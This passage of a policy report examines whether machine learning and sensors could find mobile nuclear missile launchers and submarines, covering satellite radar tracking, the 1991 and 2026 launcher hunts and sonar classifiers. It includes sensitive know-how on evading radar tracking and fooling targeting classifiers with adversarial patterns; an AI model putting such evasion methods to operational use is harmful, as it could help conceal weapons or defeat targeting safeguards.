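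The remaining steps of the kill chain add to the delay. How precise the location has to be depends on the weapon. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within about 2.9 km, so one warhead would cover nearly 6 km of road. A missile from a US submarine 4,000 km away would take 14 minutes to arrive. If the United States fired knowing a launcher's current location, it would need about eight warheads to cover the roads the launcher could reach in that time at 40 km/h. If the sighting was an hour old when the warheads landed, it would need about 150. A conventional weapon has to hit the launcher almost directly, so somebody has to track the vehicle until impact.

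Li concluded that 20 Chinese launchers could not survive by driving around if the United States knew their positions, because it had enough warheads to cover the roads. The launchers would have to avoid being tracked.

### Tracking moving vehicles from space

A satellite with a camera takes separate pictures, and radar can follow a vehicle between them. The Doppler effect, which also reveals a warhead's wobble, lets software remove everything stationary and leave moving vehicles as bright dots. Engineers call this *ground moving target indication*. A dot shows a vehicle's position and speed but usually little about what the vehicle is, so the launcher has to be identified in an image first.

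Software then has to link the detections into tracks. Discoverer II, a late-1990s plan for 24 radar satellites, would have predicted a vehicle's position from its speed and the road map. At a junction, the software would have continued the track along every road out. If each junction has three roads out, five junctions produce 243 possible routes. Machine learning could rank these routes based on launchers' past movements, although a crew that knows this can choose an unusual one.

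Congress ended Discoverer II in 2000 over doubts about its cost and schedule. Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, analysed the successor that the Pentagon was planning in 2007 but never deployed. It would have had 21 satellites 1,000 km up. Each could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before handing over to the next, and could detect a vehicle moving towards or away from it at speeds as low as 2.4 km/h.

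He found several simple ways to interrupt the tracking. A launcher driving 3 m from a row of three-storey buildings would be hidden whenever the satellite was less than 51 degrees above the horizon on that side. The radar also cannot detect moving targets almost directly beneath it, so the satellite would have less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher. On a road lined with trees, the satellite would have almost no chance of detecting it.

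A launcher's direction also affects whether the radar can detect it, because the radar measures only speed towards or away from the satellite. A launcher driving at 20 km/h across the radar's line of sight disappears for 36 to 100 seconds, during which it covers 200 to 560 m. The radar can pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy junction the operator may not know which of the reappearing dots is the launcher.

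The crew could also put the launcher inside a box with flat, slightly tilted sides that reflect radar waves away from the satellite. Li calculated that reducing the launcher's radar cross-section from 10 square metres to 2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. At 0.2 square metres the United States would need 200, and at the theoretical limit of 0.01, more than 2,000. He wrote that the United States could defeat these measures only by building many more satellites, so that several could watch the same place at once, and giving them much more powerful radars. He thought both would be expensive and technically difficult.

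The number of satellites is the most dated part of his analysis. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has been launching a new constellation into low orbit since May 2024. The 15th launch was on 22 November 2026, according to Dinner in *SpaceX sends classified US spy satellites to orbit in early-morning launch*. The agency hasn't disclosed how many satellites that launch carried or what technology is on board, so the launches are not evidence of continuous radar coverage. Companies such as Finland's ICEYE also sell radar images taken at night and through cloud.

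If the United States does have a few hundred suitable radars in orbit, several of Li's tricks stop working. A building hides a launcher from one direction only, and a vehicle moving across one satellite's line of sight is moving towards or away from another satellite. Trees on both sides of the road would still hide the launcher. If each radar had the antenna Li assumed but only a fiftieth of the power, the United States would, by his equation, need about 200 satellites to follow even a launcher with no box around it.

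The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office have also been planning satellites specifically to track vehicles on the ground. In August 2025 the Space Force intended to launch the first of them over the following year, according to *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025). It has since set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. The officer nominated to lead the Space Force ranked this tracking among his top priorities, according to *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities* (Wolfe, 2026).

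For 2026, the Space Force asked for more than $1 billion to develop the ground-tracking satellites. Congress cut that to $719 million and moved another $189.5 million into buying them, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account*. For 2027, the Space Force asked for $1 billion to buy the satellites and more than $1 billion to develop them.

Tracking aircraft from space is now getting more money. The same request included more than $7 billion to buy satellites for tracking aircraft. Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI* described this as a possible change of priorities, since the Space Force had expected ground tracking to be ready first. SpaceX won a $4.16 billion contract for the aircraft-tracking satellites, which should be in orbit by 2028, according to Military Times' *SpaceX awarded $4 billion Space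 Force contract to track airborne threats* (2026). Success in tracking aircraft would not show that the United States can also track mobile launchers, which, unlike aircraft in flight, can stop and hide under trees.

Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems* notes that Air Force leaders say they are now much better able to track moving targets from space but have not explained why. Li's analysis is old and concerns a system that never flew, but it shows its calculations. Until the Pentagon publishes a comparable analysis, it is reasonable to believe that US tracking has improved a lot since 2007 and to doubt that it is continuous against crews who are trying to hide.

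### How launchers hide and how searchers respond

Satellites cannot see a launcher inside a tunnel, but they can photograph the tunnel being built. Because tunnels do not move, searchers can then watch the entrances and wait for the launcher to come out.

How well that works depends on how often a satellite passes overhead. In one Chinese exercise that Li cites, the crew took 27 minutes to prepare and launch a missile. If they did all of that in the open, a satellite that passed once an hour would have a 45% chance of seeing them, and one that passed every ten minutes would see them at least twice. Crews can reduce the risk by doing part of the work under cover.

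Decoys cause a different problem, because the software may correctly recognise the shape of a launcher but mistake a decoy for a real one. If a state adds 40 convincing decoys to 20 real launchers, only a third of the vehicles that a perfect shape detector finds are real. Searchers can also look for signs that are harder to copy, such as guards, maintenance visits, engine heat and the deep tracks of a heavy vehicle on soft ground. An inflatable dummy would lack most of these signs, but a real launcher vehicle carrying a dummy missile would show nearly all of them. Li thinks China may have used such vehicles in exercises, though they are expensive, so a state can afford only a limited number.

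Camouflage nets can hide a launcher's outline and distort its infrared signal. Radar gets through many nets, and longer radar wavelengths also pass through leaves but show less detail. Software may not recognise a covered launcher, but it can detect a new lump in a clearing by comparing images of the same place taken on different days. This method also flags new haystacks and parked lorries, so false hits are again a problem.

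Crews can also time their movements to avoid satellites, which follow predictable orbits. Li recommended that China move its launchers in peacetime, under cloud, on routes that are hard to observe by satellite. However, radar works through cloud. More satellites shorten the gaps between passes, and an operator can slightly change a satellite's orbit so that it passes when the crew doesn't expect it. A large constellation may leave no gap long enough to use, unless its operators need the satellites elsewhere.

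The newest countermeasure targets the classifier itself. Someone with a copy of a neural network can calculate which small changes to an image will lower the network's score the most, then paint a pattern that produces them. Stewart describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that a Google classifier labelled as a rifle. Experts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere told him that China and Russia would very probably try to trick a missile-hunting system.

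A pattern on a launcher would be harder to design than one on a turtle. From orbit the vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels, so fine detail blurs, and the pattern has to work in changing light and from many angles. The adversary also won't have the secret classifier. It can train a substitute, and patterns that fool one network often fool another, but it can't be sure that its pattern will work. To counter such patterns, searchers can add altered images to the training data, use several different networks, or check with radar, which doesn't register colour.

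Steven Walker, who then headed the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Stewart that people still had to review the results "because these systems can be fooled". Human review catches false hits but is much less help in finding missed launchers, because analysts don't see the tiles that the network rejects. In the example of 100,000 tiles, where the detector missed two launchers, an analyst who checked 1,000 rejected tiles at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. Searchers could learn more by painting patterns meant to fool the detector on their own launchers and testing whether their own satellites still find them.

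## What did the wars of 1991 and 2026 show about hunting mobile launchers?

The air wars of 1991 and 2026 were a harder test of launcher hunting than any search of satellite images, because the launcher crews knew that aircraft were looking for them. In 1991 a US-led coalition hunted Iraq's launchers, and from 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel hunted Iran's. Neither Iraq nor Iran fired a missile with a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead. Missile fire fell steeply in both wars, but the evidence that the attackers had destroyed the launchers was much weaker than their first claims suggested.

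### The Scud hunt of 1991

The coalition fought Iraq from 17 January to 28 February 1991 to drive its army out of Kuwait. Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The general in charge of the US air forces called the Scud "a lousy weapon", according to the Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. But leaders in Washington worried more about the political effects, and the air forces came under enormous pressure to stop the attacks.

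According to *Scud War, Round Two* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against Scud targets, about 58 a day. American and British commandos also searched on the ground and marked targets with lasers. One team reportedly found nine mobile launchers under a bridge on the highway from Baghdad to Amman.

Coalition aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. That number was suspicious because General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, had said the allies had identified only 20 Iraqi ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Commanders announced that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers and 30 fixed ones.

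After the war, the US Air Force commissioned a large study, the Gulf War Air Power Survey. According to the Department of Defense's summary, most and possibly all of the 100 reported strikes hit decoys, other vehicles or other objects that looked like Scuds on the sensors. Even if ten of the targets had been real launchers, precision would have been only 10%. The Survey called the hunt the "most frustrating and least satisfactory" part of the air campaign, as quoted in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay by secretaryrofdefenserock on the history of such hunts. The essay describes a similar failure in the Second World War, when Allied ground troops had to overrun the launch sites of Germany's V-weapons to stop the attacks.

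Iraq maintained that the coalition had not hit any launchers. A spokesman for the UN inspectors said Iraq had destroyed some launchers under UN supervision and claimed to have scrapped the rest itself, according to Time. The inspectors had no evidence to disprove the Iraqi account, and a Pentagon spokesman conceded that the damage "was less than we previously thought". The inspectors could not confirm that six weeks of bombing had destroyed any mobile launchers, though some may have been destroyed, since Iraq had good reason to deny losses.

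Scud fire nevertheless fell from an average of five missiles a day in the first ten days to one a day in the remaining 33. A US military account on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive of Gulf War documents, attributes the drop to the hunt. That is plausible, because crews that expect aircraft overhead have to spend more time hiding and less time firing. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, since commandos uncovered preparations for a final salvo of up to 29, meant to overwhelm Israel's Patriot batteries. One missile a day was still dangerous. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

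### What the Maven Smart System did in Iran

By 2026 the US military had software for several steps of the kill chain in one system, the Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir built the system, which grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since.

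Computer-vision models search satellite images and live drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. The system shows the detection on a map with other data, such as radar, intercepted signals, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. If an officer decides to attack, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by how soon they could strike, their distance and the fuel they need. The officer picks one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand.

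Maven also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The model used in Iran was Anthropic's Claude, which let officers ask questions about the data in ordinary English and could look for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the targeting system, since it was one part of Maven.

Maven seems to save a lot of work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. That figure is weak evidence about hunting mobile launchers, because planners could prepare the first day's targets long in advance, and many were presumably buildings and bases.

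Stanley said US forces used the system throughout the campaign, against 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is about one target every four minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports. On 16 April he told reporters that his teams used AI "every single day" and that people were always in the loop, according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

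None of these statements describes how accurate the software was. In US military tests in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against about 84% for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. The tests didn't measure how well it finds launchers whose crews are hiding them. The software has changed since, and no newer figure appears to be public. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had done in Iran, and Cooper didn't name the systems his staff used.

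### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school long before the strike.

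Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and attributed it to "human error in wartime". In his account of the preliminary assessment, Klare also says that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and no public evidence settles the question.

The strike does show that old data can lead a targeting system to hit the wrong place, even if its software ranks weapons and passes orders in seconds. An image classifier might not have helped either, because a building can look much the same from above after its use changes. Somebody had to look up the building's current use and correct the map. Information about a fixed building can be years old before it causes a disaster, but information about a mobile launcher can be out of date within an hour.

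### How Iran hid its launchers

On 10 March Central Command released thermal footage of strikes on launchers hidden under bridges and trees, in bunkers and in urban areas. By then US and Israeli forces had reportedly destroyed more than 300 launchers, according to *Iranian ballistic missile launchers taken out in US strikes* (Hilotin, 2026). The footage is good evidence that the attackers could find some concealed launchers, but it can't show what share they found, because it includes only launchers they didn't miss.

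Iran had spent decades preparing tunnels and caves for its missile force. US intelligence sources told CNN that some crews drove out, fired and moved before aircraft could find them (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, early April). The tunnels were the main reason more launchers had not been destroyed.

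The United States had a limited stock of bombs that could reach deep bunkers, and planners wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. So at many sites they chose to seal the entrances instead of destroying the sites and the missiles inside, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Aircraft also cratered the roads outside and attacked the bulldozers that Iran sent to clear the rubble.

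Striking tunnel entrances is much easier than hunting vehicles, because the entrances do not move. These strikes may have done more to stop Iranian missile fire than any software that recognised launchers in the open, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two.

### Half the launchers, or a quarter?

The public estimates of how many launchers survived differ by a factor of three. Kurdistan 24's *Iran Digging for Buried Missile Launchers* reports the Israeli military's first figure, given a week into the war. The American estimates all come from anonymous officials. CNN published one in April and a higher one in May, in Cohen and Bertrand's *Iran rebuilding military industrial base faster than expected, already producing drones*.

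| Date (2026) | Whose estimate | Iran's launchers | Are buried launchers counted as surviving? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Israeli military | about 75% destroyed | Not stated | Kurdistan 24 |
| Early April | US intelligence | about half intact | Possibly | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% operational | No | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early May | US intelligence | about 70% still in service | Not stated | Oman Observer |
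| Late May | US intelligence | about two-thirds survived | Possibly | Cohen and Bertrand |

The two April estimates are compatible. If Iran began with 100 launchers and the strikes destroyed 50 and buried 25, American analysts could count the buried ones and call half the launchers intact, while Israeli officers could exclude them and call a quarter operational. The Pentagon's spokesman called CNN's April report "completely wrong" but gave no count of his own. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 28 March, lists more than 11,000 targets struck but gives no separate figure for launchers.

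Israel's estimate of the share of Iran's launchers that remained hardly changed over four weeks of heavy bombing. It was about 25% on 7 March and 20 to 25% in early April. Israel may have overestimated Iran's losses in March, or Iran may have been digging out launchers almost as fast as the strikes buried or destroyed others.

The rise in the American estimate from half to two-thirds is also odd. Cohen and Bertrand's sources attributed it partly to the ceasefire that began in early April, which gave Iran time to dig out buried launchers. But if the April estimate already counted those launchers as intact, digging them out should not have raised the later figure. Analysts may have left some buried launchers out in April, or decided later that strikes had destroyed fewer than they had thought. Iran was also replacing launchers. The public reports don't show how much each contributed.

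Satellite images confirm that Iran dug out tunnel entrances. On 10 April a loader was clearing one at a base near Khomeyn, and by 12 May Iran had reopened four of five at Dezful. L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* (2026) reports CNN's finding that by the end of May Iran had reopened 50 of the 69 entrances hit at 18 underground sites. It had also filled almost all the craters in the roads. An open entrance doesn't show how many launchers are inside, but a base may need only one open entrance to get them out.

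That month, Cooper told Congress that the campaign had destroyed 90% of Iran's defence industry and that Iran could not rebuild for years. One of Cohen and Bertrand's sources said the delay would last months.

Estimates of Iran's remaining missiles vary even more. Israeli ministers heard in early April that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. American analysts judged in May that Iran had kept about 70% of its pre-war stock, or about 2,100 missiles if it started with the 3,000 that Hilotin cites. In November the Wall Street Journal reported a US estimate of 1,500 to 2,500, according to the Israeli journalist Ben Ari in *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"* (2026). That figure may include new missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury* (2026) found signs of underground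 activity at Iran's three largest production sites, consistent with reports that assembly had resumed.

Independent checks came late because Planet Labs and other commercial satellite companies held back images of the region until a few months before that study appeared in October. In 1991, UN inspectors could look on the ground for evidence of the kills that commanders had claimed. Nobody appears to have made a comparable inspection in Iran, so even the more cautious estimates could be wrong.

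### Why missile fire fell by 90%

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had dropped 90% since the start of the war. That figure measures launches, which several kinds of damage can reduce.

A *destroyed* launcher will never fire again. A *trapped* launcher is intact but stuck behind a blocked entrance or a cratered road, and it can return to use once a crew clears the way. A *suppressed* launcher can still fire, but its crew fires less often because coming into the open is dangerous. Analysts may be able to see a wreck or a blocked tunnel in images, but they usually have to infer suppression from the drop in fire.

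The launch rate depends on how many launchers crews can use and how often they fire each one:

launches per day = usable launchers × launches per usable launcher per day.

In the earlier example of 100 launchers, 50 were destroyed, 25 were trapped and 25 were still usable. If each usable launcher fired as often as before, missile fire would fall by 75%. If the crews also fired only 40% as often, it would fall by 90%, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Yet half the launchers would still exist, and the 25 trapped ones could fire again once bulldozers had dug them out.

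Even the Israeli claim of 7 March implies some suppression. If strikes had destroyed 75% of the launchers and the others had kept firing at the old rate, launches would have fallen by 75%, not 90%. Fear of attack is only one possible explanation for the further drop. Strikes also killed senior leaders and damaged roads, and Iran may have rationed its missiles for a long war. The drop is also measured from the opening days, when Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, a rate it might not have kept up even if nobody had attacked its launchers.

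The distinction between suppressing, trapping and destroying launchers mattered little to the people under attack until the bombing stopped. A missile stuck in a blocked tunnel does no damage that day, and defenders with a limited stock of interceptors have fewer missiles to shoot down. But a suppressed launcher can fire again once the aircraft leave, and a trapped one can fire once crews dig it out, while a destroyed launcher is lost until the enemy builds a replacement.

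### From Iran to a disarming nuclear strike

If US intelligence is roughly right, the 2026 hunt destroyed far more launchers than the 1991 hunt. AI may explain some of the difference, but the two wars also differed in many other ways. In 2026 the attackers had drones that could watch an area for hours, more precise weapons, and a network of underground bases to aim at. Measuring AI's contribution would require comparing similar searches with and without the software, including the launchers each one missed, and no such comparison is public.

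The campaign is also a poor guide to whether a state could disarm a nuclear adversary. American and Israeli aircraft controlled the sky over Iran and could return to the same places for more than five weeks. To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost every launcher within minutes or hours, perhaps against working air defences. By the US estimate of early April, about half of Iran's launchers were still intact after five weeks.

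Warning satellites could also locate Iran's launchers whenever they fired. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would want to strike before any launch, so it would lack that information.

Suppression is much less useful against nuclear missiles. A crew with conventional missiles has to come out repeatedly to do much damage, and may reasonably decide that the next shot isn't worth the risk, but a nuclear crew needs to survive in the open only once. Trapping a launcher in a tunnel also isn't enough unless the attacker can keep the tunnel shut, since a crew that digs itself out a week later can still retaliate.

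The Iranian campaign might understate the danger to a nuclear force, because a nuclear warhead destroys launchers over a much wider area than a conventional one. A nuclear attacker could therefore act on less precise or older sightings than the crews hunting in Iran could. Neither war tested such an attack or its effect on launchers in deep tunnels.

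## Can machine learning help find submarines that carry nuclear missiles?

Navies search for submerged submarines mostly by sound, and machine learning can help them recognise faint noises. Published evidence suggests the improvement is modest, because modern missile submarines make very little noise and the sea distorts it.

The United States, Russia and China all keep a significant share of their long-range nuclear warheads on submarines, which are up to about 170 m long and 13 m across. Much of the public analysis of how to find these submarines comes from *Undersea nuclear forces* by Stefanick (2025), who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985.

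### Listening for a submarine

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It does this without revealing the listener, but it generally measures only the submarine's direction. To work out the distance, the listener has to move and take more bearings, or compare bearings with a second listener.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. It can detect even a silent submarine, although a coating on the hull absorbs part of the pulse. The submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so they have time to avoid detection.

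Sound travels faster in warm water and under high pressure, and it bends towards water where it travels more slowly. In the upper ocean, where the water usually gets colder with depth, sound bends downwards. In deep water the rising pressure can bend it back up. A hydrophone may therefore miss a submarine at one distance but detect it when it is farther away.

Sound also fades as it spreads, and the seabed absorbs some of it. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can make the sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. The sound that reaches the hydrophone must then be distinguished from the noise of ships, waves and animals. In deep parts of the South China Sea, that noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

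Detection ranges vary. Stefanick reproduces a 2021 Chinese naval study that estimated how far away two US systems could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-km-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| US system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophones towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long row of hydrophones on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

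A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly, so the shorter ranges apply. The quietest boats are hard to detect even at close range. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

### Magnetism and wakes

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a sensor can detect this from about 1 km away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could detect a submarine at 6 km, but the signal there is 216 times weaker than at 1 km. Stefanick adds that decoys could easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

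A moving submarine also leaves a turbulent wake, which can spread to the surface and change the pattern of small waves. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the change, and both superpowers studied the effect during the Cold War. According to Chinese simulations, the chance of detection drops sharply in strong wind or if the submarine is slow or deep. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep.

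Lasers in orbit could search the upper layers of clear water, but not through cloud, which covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

### What machine learning can add

Engineers usually turn sound into a picture before giving it to a neural network. Software cuts the recording into short pieces and measures the energy at each frequency in each piece. A steadily turning machine produces a constant tone, which appears in the picture as a thin line. A network can learn which combinations of lines belong to which kind of vessel, and it may detect a line too faint or broken for an operator to notice.

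Suppose a neural network can detect a signal half as strong as older software needs. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so the detection range grows by 41% (a factor of √2). A shipbuilder can cancel this useful gain by halving the submarine's noise. Stefanick notes that neural networks still do worse as the signal weakens relative to the background noise, and that the best results come from combining them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing.

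Software can also combine data from many weak sensors. Suppose three hydrophones each have a 50% chance of detecting a submarine and a 1% chance of reporting one that is not there. If the software raises an alarm only when at least two hydrophones report a submarine, it still detects the submarine 50% of the time, but the false-alarm rate falls to 0.03%. As with warning satellites, these figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent, and one passing tanker could cause false reports from all three. Combining the raw recordings would reveal weaker signals than combining yes-or-no reports, but the sensors would have to send far more data, which is difficult under water.

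When false alarms become too dense, any tracking program starts to lose real targets, even with unlimited computing power.

A third use is to direct underwater drones. Software could keep a map of where a submarine might be and send each drone where a new measurement would narrow the possibilities most. Energy is a harder problem than navigation. A nuclear submarine can stay at sea for months, but Chinese researchers calculated that a large drone with an advanced power source would run out of energy after about 30 hours at 19 km/h (560 km) or 12 days at 9.3 km/h (2,780 km).

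### What tests on ship noise measure

Academic researchers test their classifiers on public recordings of ordinary vessels. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) reports that a small neural network correctly classified 99.1% of test clips from ShipsEar, a widely used collection of these recordings.

The figure depends heavily on how researchers divide the data. If they cut each recording into five-second clips and put some in the training set and others in the test set, the network can do well by recognising a particular engine or one day's background noise. Another team kept each recording entirely in one set, and a standard network then classified only 64.0% correctly. The team's own method reached 70.3%. The two studies also used different models and prepared the sound differently, so the way they divided the data may not explain the whole gap.

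The collections are also small and contain the wrong vessels. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026), which adapts large speech models to ship noise, uses 2,223 five-second clips from ShipsEar, or about three hours of sound. It uses more than 30,000 from DeepShip, a larger collection that covers 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. DeepShip contains no submarines, which, unlike tugs, are designed to be quiet.

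Telling a tanker from a tug is also easier than detecting a submarine in hours of sound that mostly contain none. A network of 1,000 hydrophones would produce about 17 million five-second clips a day. If the classifier mistook 0.9% of them for a submarine, it would raise about 155,000 false alarms daily. Even at one mistake per million clips, it would raise 17 false alarms a day in a search for perhaps five submarines.

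Navies have secret recordings of submarines, so their classifiers may be much better than the published ones. But an adversary can record its own submarine and play the sound through an underwater loudspeaker. Searchers could then go to the wrong place even if the classifier identified the sound correctly.

### Sixteen thousand sensors

Suppose a navy wants to watch 5 million square km of ocean at all times. A sensor with a range of 10 km covers π × 10², or 314 square km, so the navy would need about 16,000 sensors if their circles could cover the area without overlapping. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, and the most efficient pattern takes 21% more sensors, or about 19,000.

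| Detection range | Sensors without overlap | Sensors without gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
| 5 km | 64,000 | 77,000 |
| 10 km | 16,000 | 19,000 |
| 30 km | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| 60 km | 440 | 530 |

Halving the detection range quadruples the number of sensors needed. The 41% gain in range from better software would cut that number from 16,000 to 8,000, but a submarine half as noisy would bring it back to 16,000.

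A navy needs fewer sensors if it watches only the routes out to the open ocean. A single row of 13 sensors, each with a range of 10 km, would span the Miyako Strait. But China and Russia generally keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, known as *bastions*, so the submarines may never pass the sensors. American missile submarines use the open ocean, and they have tens of millions of square km to hide in.

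Drones following a submarine in relay would face a similar problem. Stefanick assumes that each drone could call the next from 10 km away. Because nobody knows where the submarine will go, about 100,000 drones would have to wait across a patrol area of 10 million square km. He considers 10 km optimistic, since the submarine's crew could probably hear a signal loud enough to carry that far.

### Trailing one submarine and finding them all

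The best evidence that a navy can track missile submarines comes from the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argue that scholars have exaggerated how hard it is to locate submarines and mobile missiles. They conclude that US intelligence had important and underrated success against both during and after the Cold War. A reviewer for the scholarly forum ISSF takes this to mean that a lack of intelligence is no obstacle to a first strike on nuclear forces.

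American attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, could follow Soviet missile submarines from port and throughout their patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". If he was right, the United States at times knew the position of every Soviet missile submarine it was responsible for watching.

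This depended on American submarines being much quieter than Soviet ones, and on Soviet ignorance. From the late 1960s John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union secrets about American submarine operations. The Soviet navy used them when it rewrote its war plans, according to an article on the USS Nautilus website. Russian submarines have since become much quieter, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or gain a similar one over China.

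Without a trail from port, the attacker has to search. Stefanick imagines ten US attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square km, roughly the size he assumes for either China's or Russia's bastions. He makes the task easy: the searchers detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and face no opposition. Moving at 10 km/h, each sweeps 200 square km an hour, so together they cover the whole area in 63 days. But the missile submarines also move, sometimes into water that the searchers have already checked. The chance of having found a particular one after *t* days is therefore about

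1 − e^(−*t*/63).

After 180 days the searchers have about a 95% chance of having found any given submarine, but only a 77% chance of having found all five. After 60 days the chance of having found all five is about 10%. They would need more than nine months to have a 95% chance of finding all five.

An attacker planning to disarm an adversary would also have to keep track of each submarine it found until it had found them all. If the United States used ten attack submarines for this, that would be a fifth of the 50 it had in 2022, and it would need many of the others to fight the rest of the war.

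Following every missile submarine from port avoids having to search for it later, but it has to begin in peacetime and continue without a break. The country that owns the submarines also knows where to look for the followers. A missile submarine can lead its pursuer past hidden seabed sensors, and ships and aircraft can then drive the pursuer off. A retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that China's missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

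### Will the oceans become transparent?

In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues estimate an 80% chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors will cover the sea finely enough to detect large objects such as submarines. They expect a dense network of sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships, drones and the seabed to pick up magnetic, chemical and biological traces as well as sound. Shipbuilders would then have to hide all of these, whereas in the Cold War they gained most by reducing noise.

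The 80% comes from expert judgement. At a workshop in 2019, the team listed the relevant technologies and estimated how strongly each would influence the others, always choosing 75% or 90%. They added opinions based on 16 publications, and software combined the numbers. Based on one of those publications, which used DNA in sea water to survey sharks, they judged it 90% likely that new kinds of sensor could detect the next generation of quiet submarines.

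When Bradbury and colleagues assumed no progress in hiding submarines, the probability rose only from 80% to 88%. They conclude that concealment will matter much less than it used to. But the difference is small partly because they gave concealment less weight than either of the two factors that favour detection. They did not calculate a detection range, a number of sensors or a false-alarm rate, so their study is better evidence of what some scientists expected in 2019 than of what a sensor network could do.

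Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, an advance he calls "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

Stefanick expects that for at least 20 years, new technology will protect missile submarines more than it exposes them. A navy defending its home waters can record them continuously and often knows which vessels are there, so it has better training data than an intruder. It can also use decoys. The designers of Surrogat, a Russian drone, say it can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 km. Undersea sensors and their cables are also vulnerable. In 2021 a Norwegian undersea surveillance network lost its connection when something cut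 its cables.

The sceptics have the better technical case because they deal with range, noise and false alarms. But they can judge only what is public, and if Long and Green are right, outside experts underestimated secret US tracking for decades. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes an earlier fear of a breakthrough, a "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, which nobody could fully disprove because a new invention was always possible.

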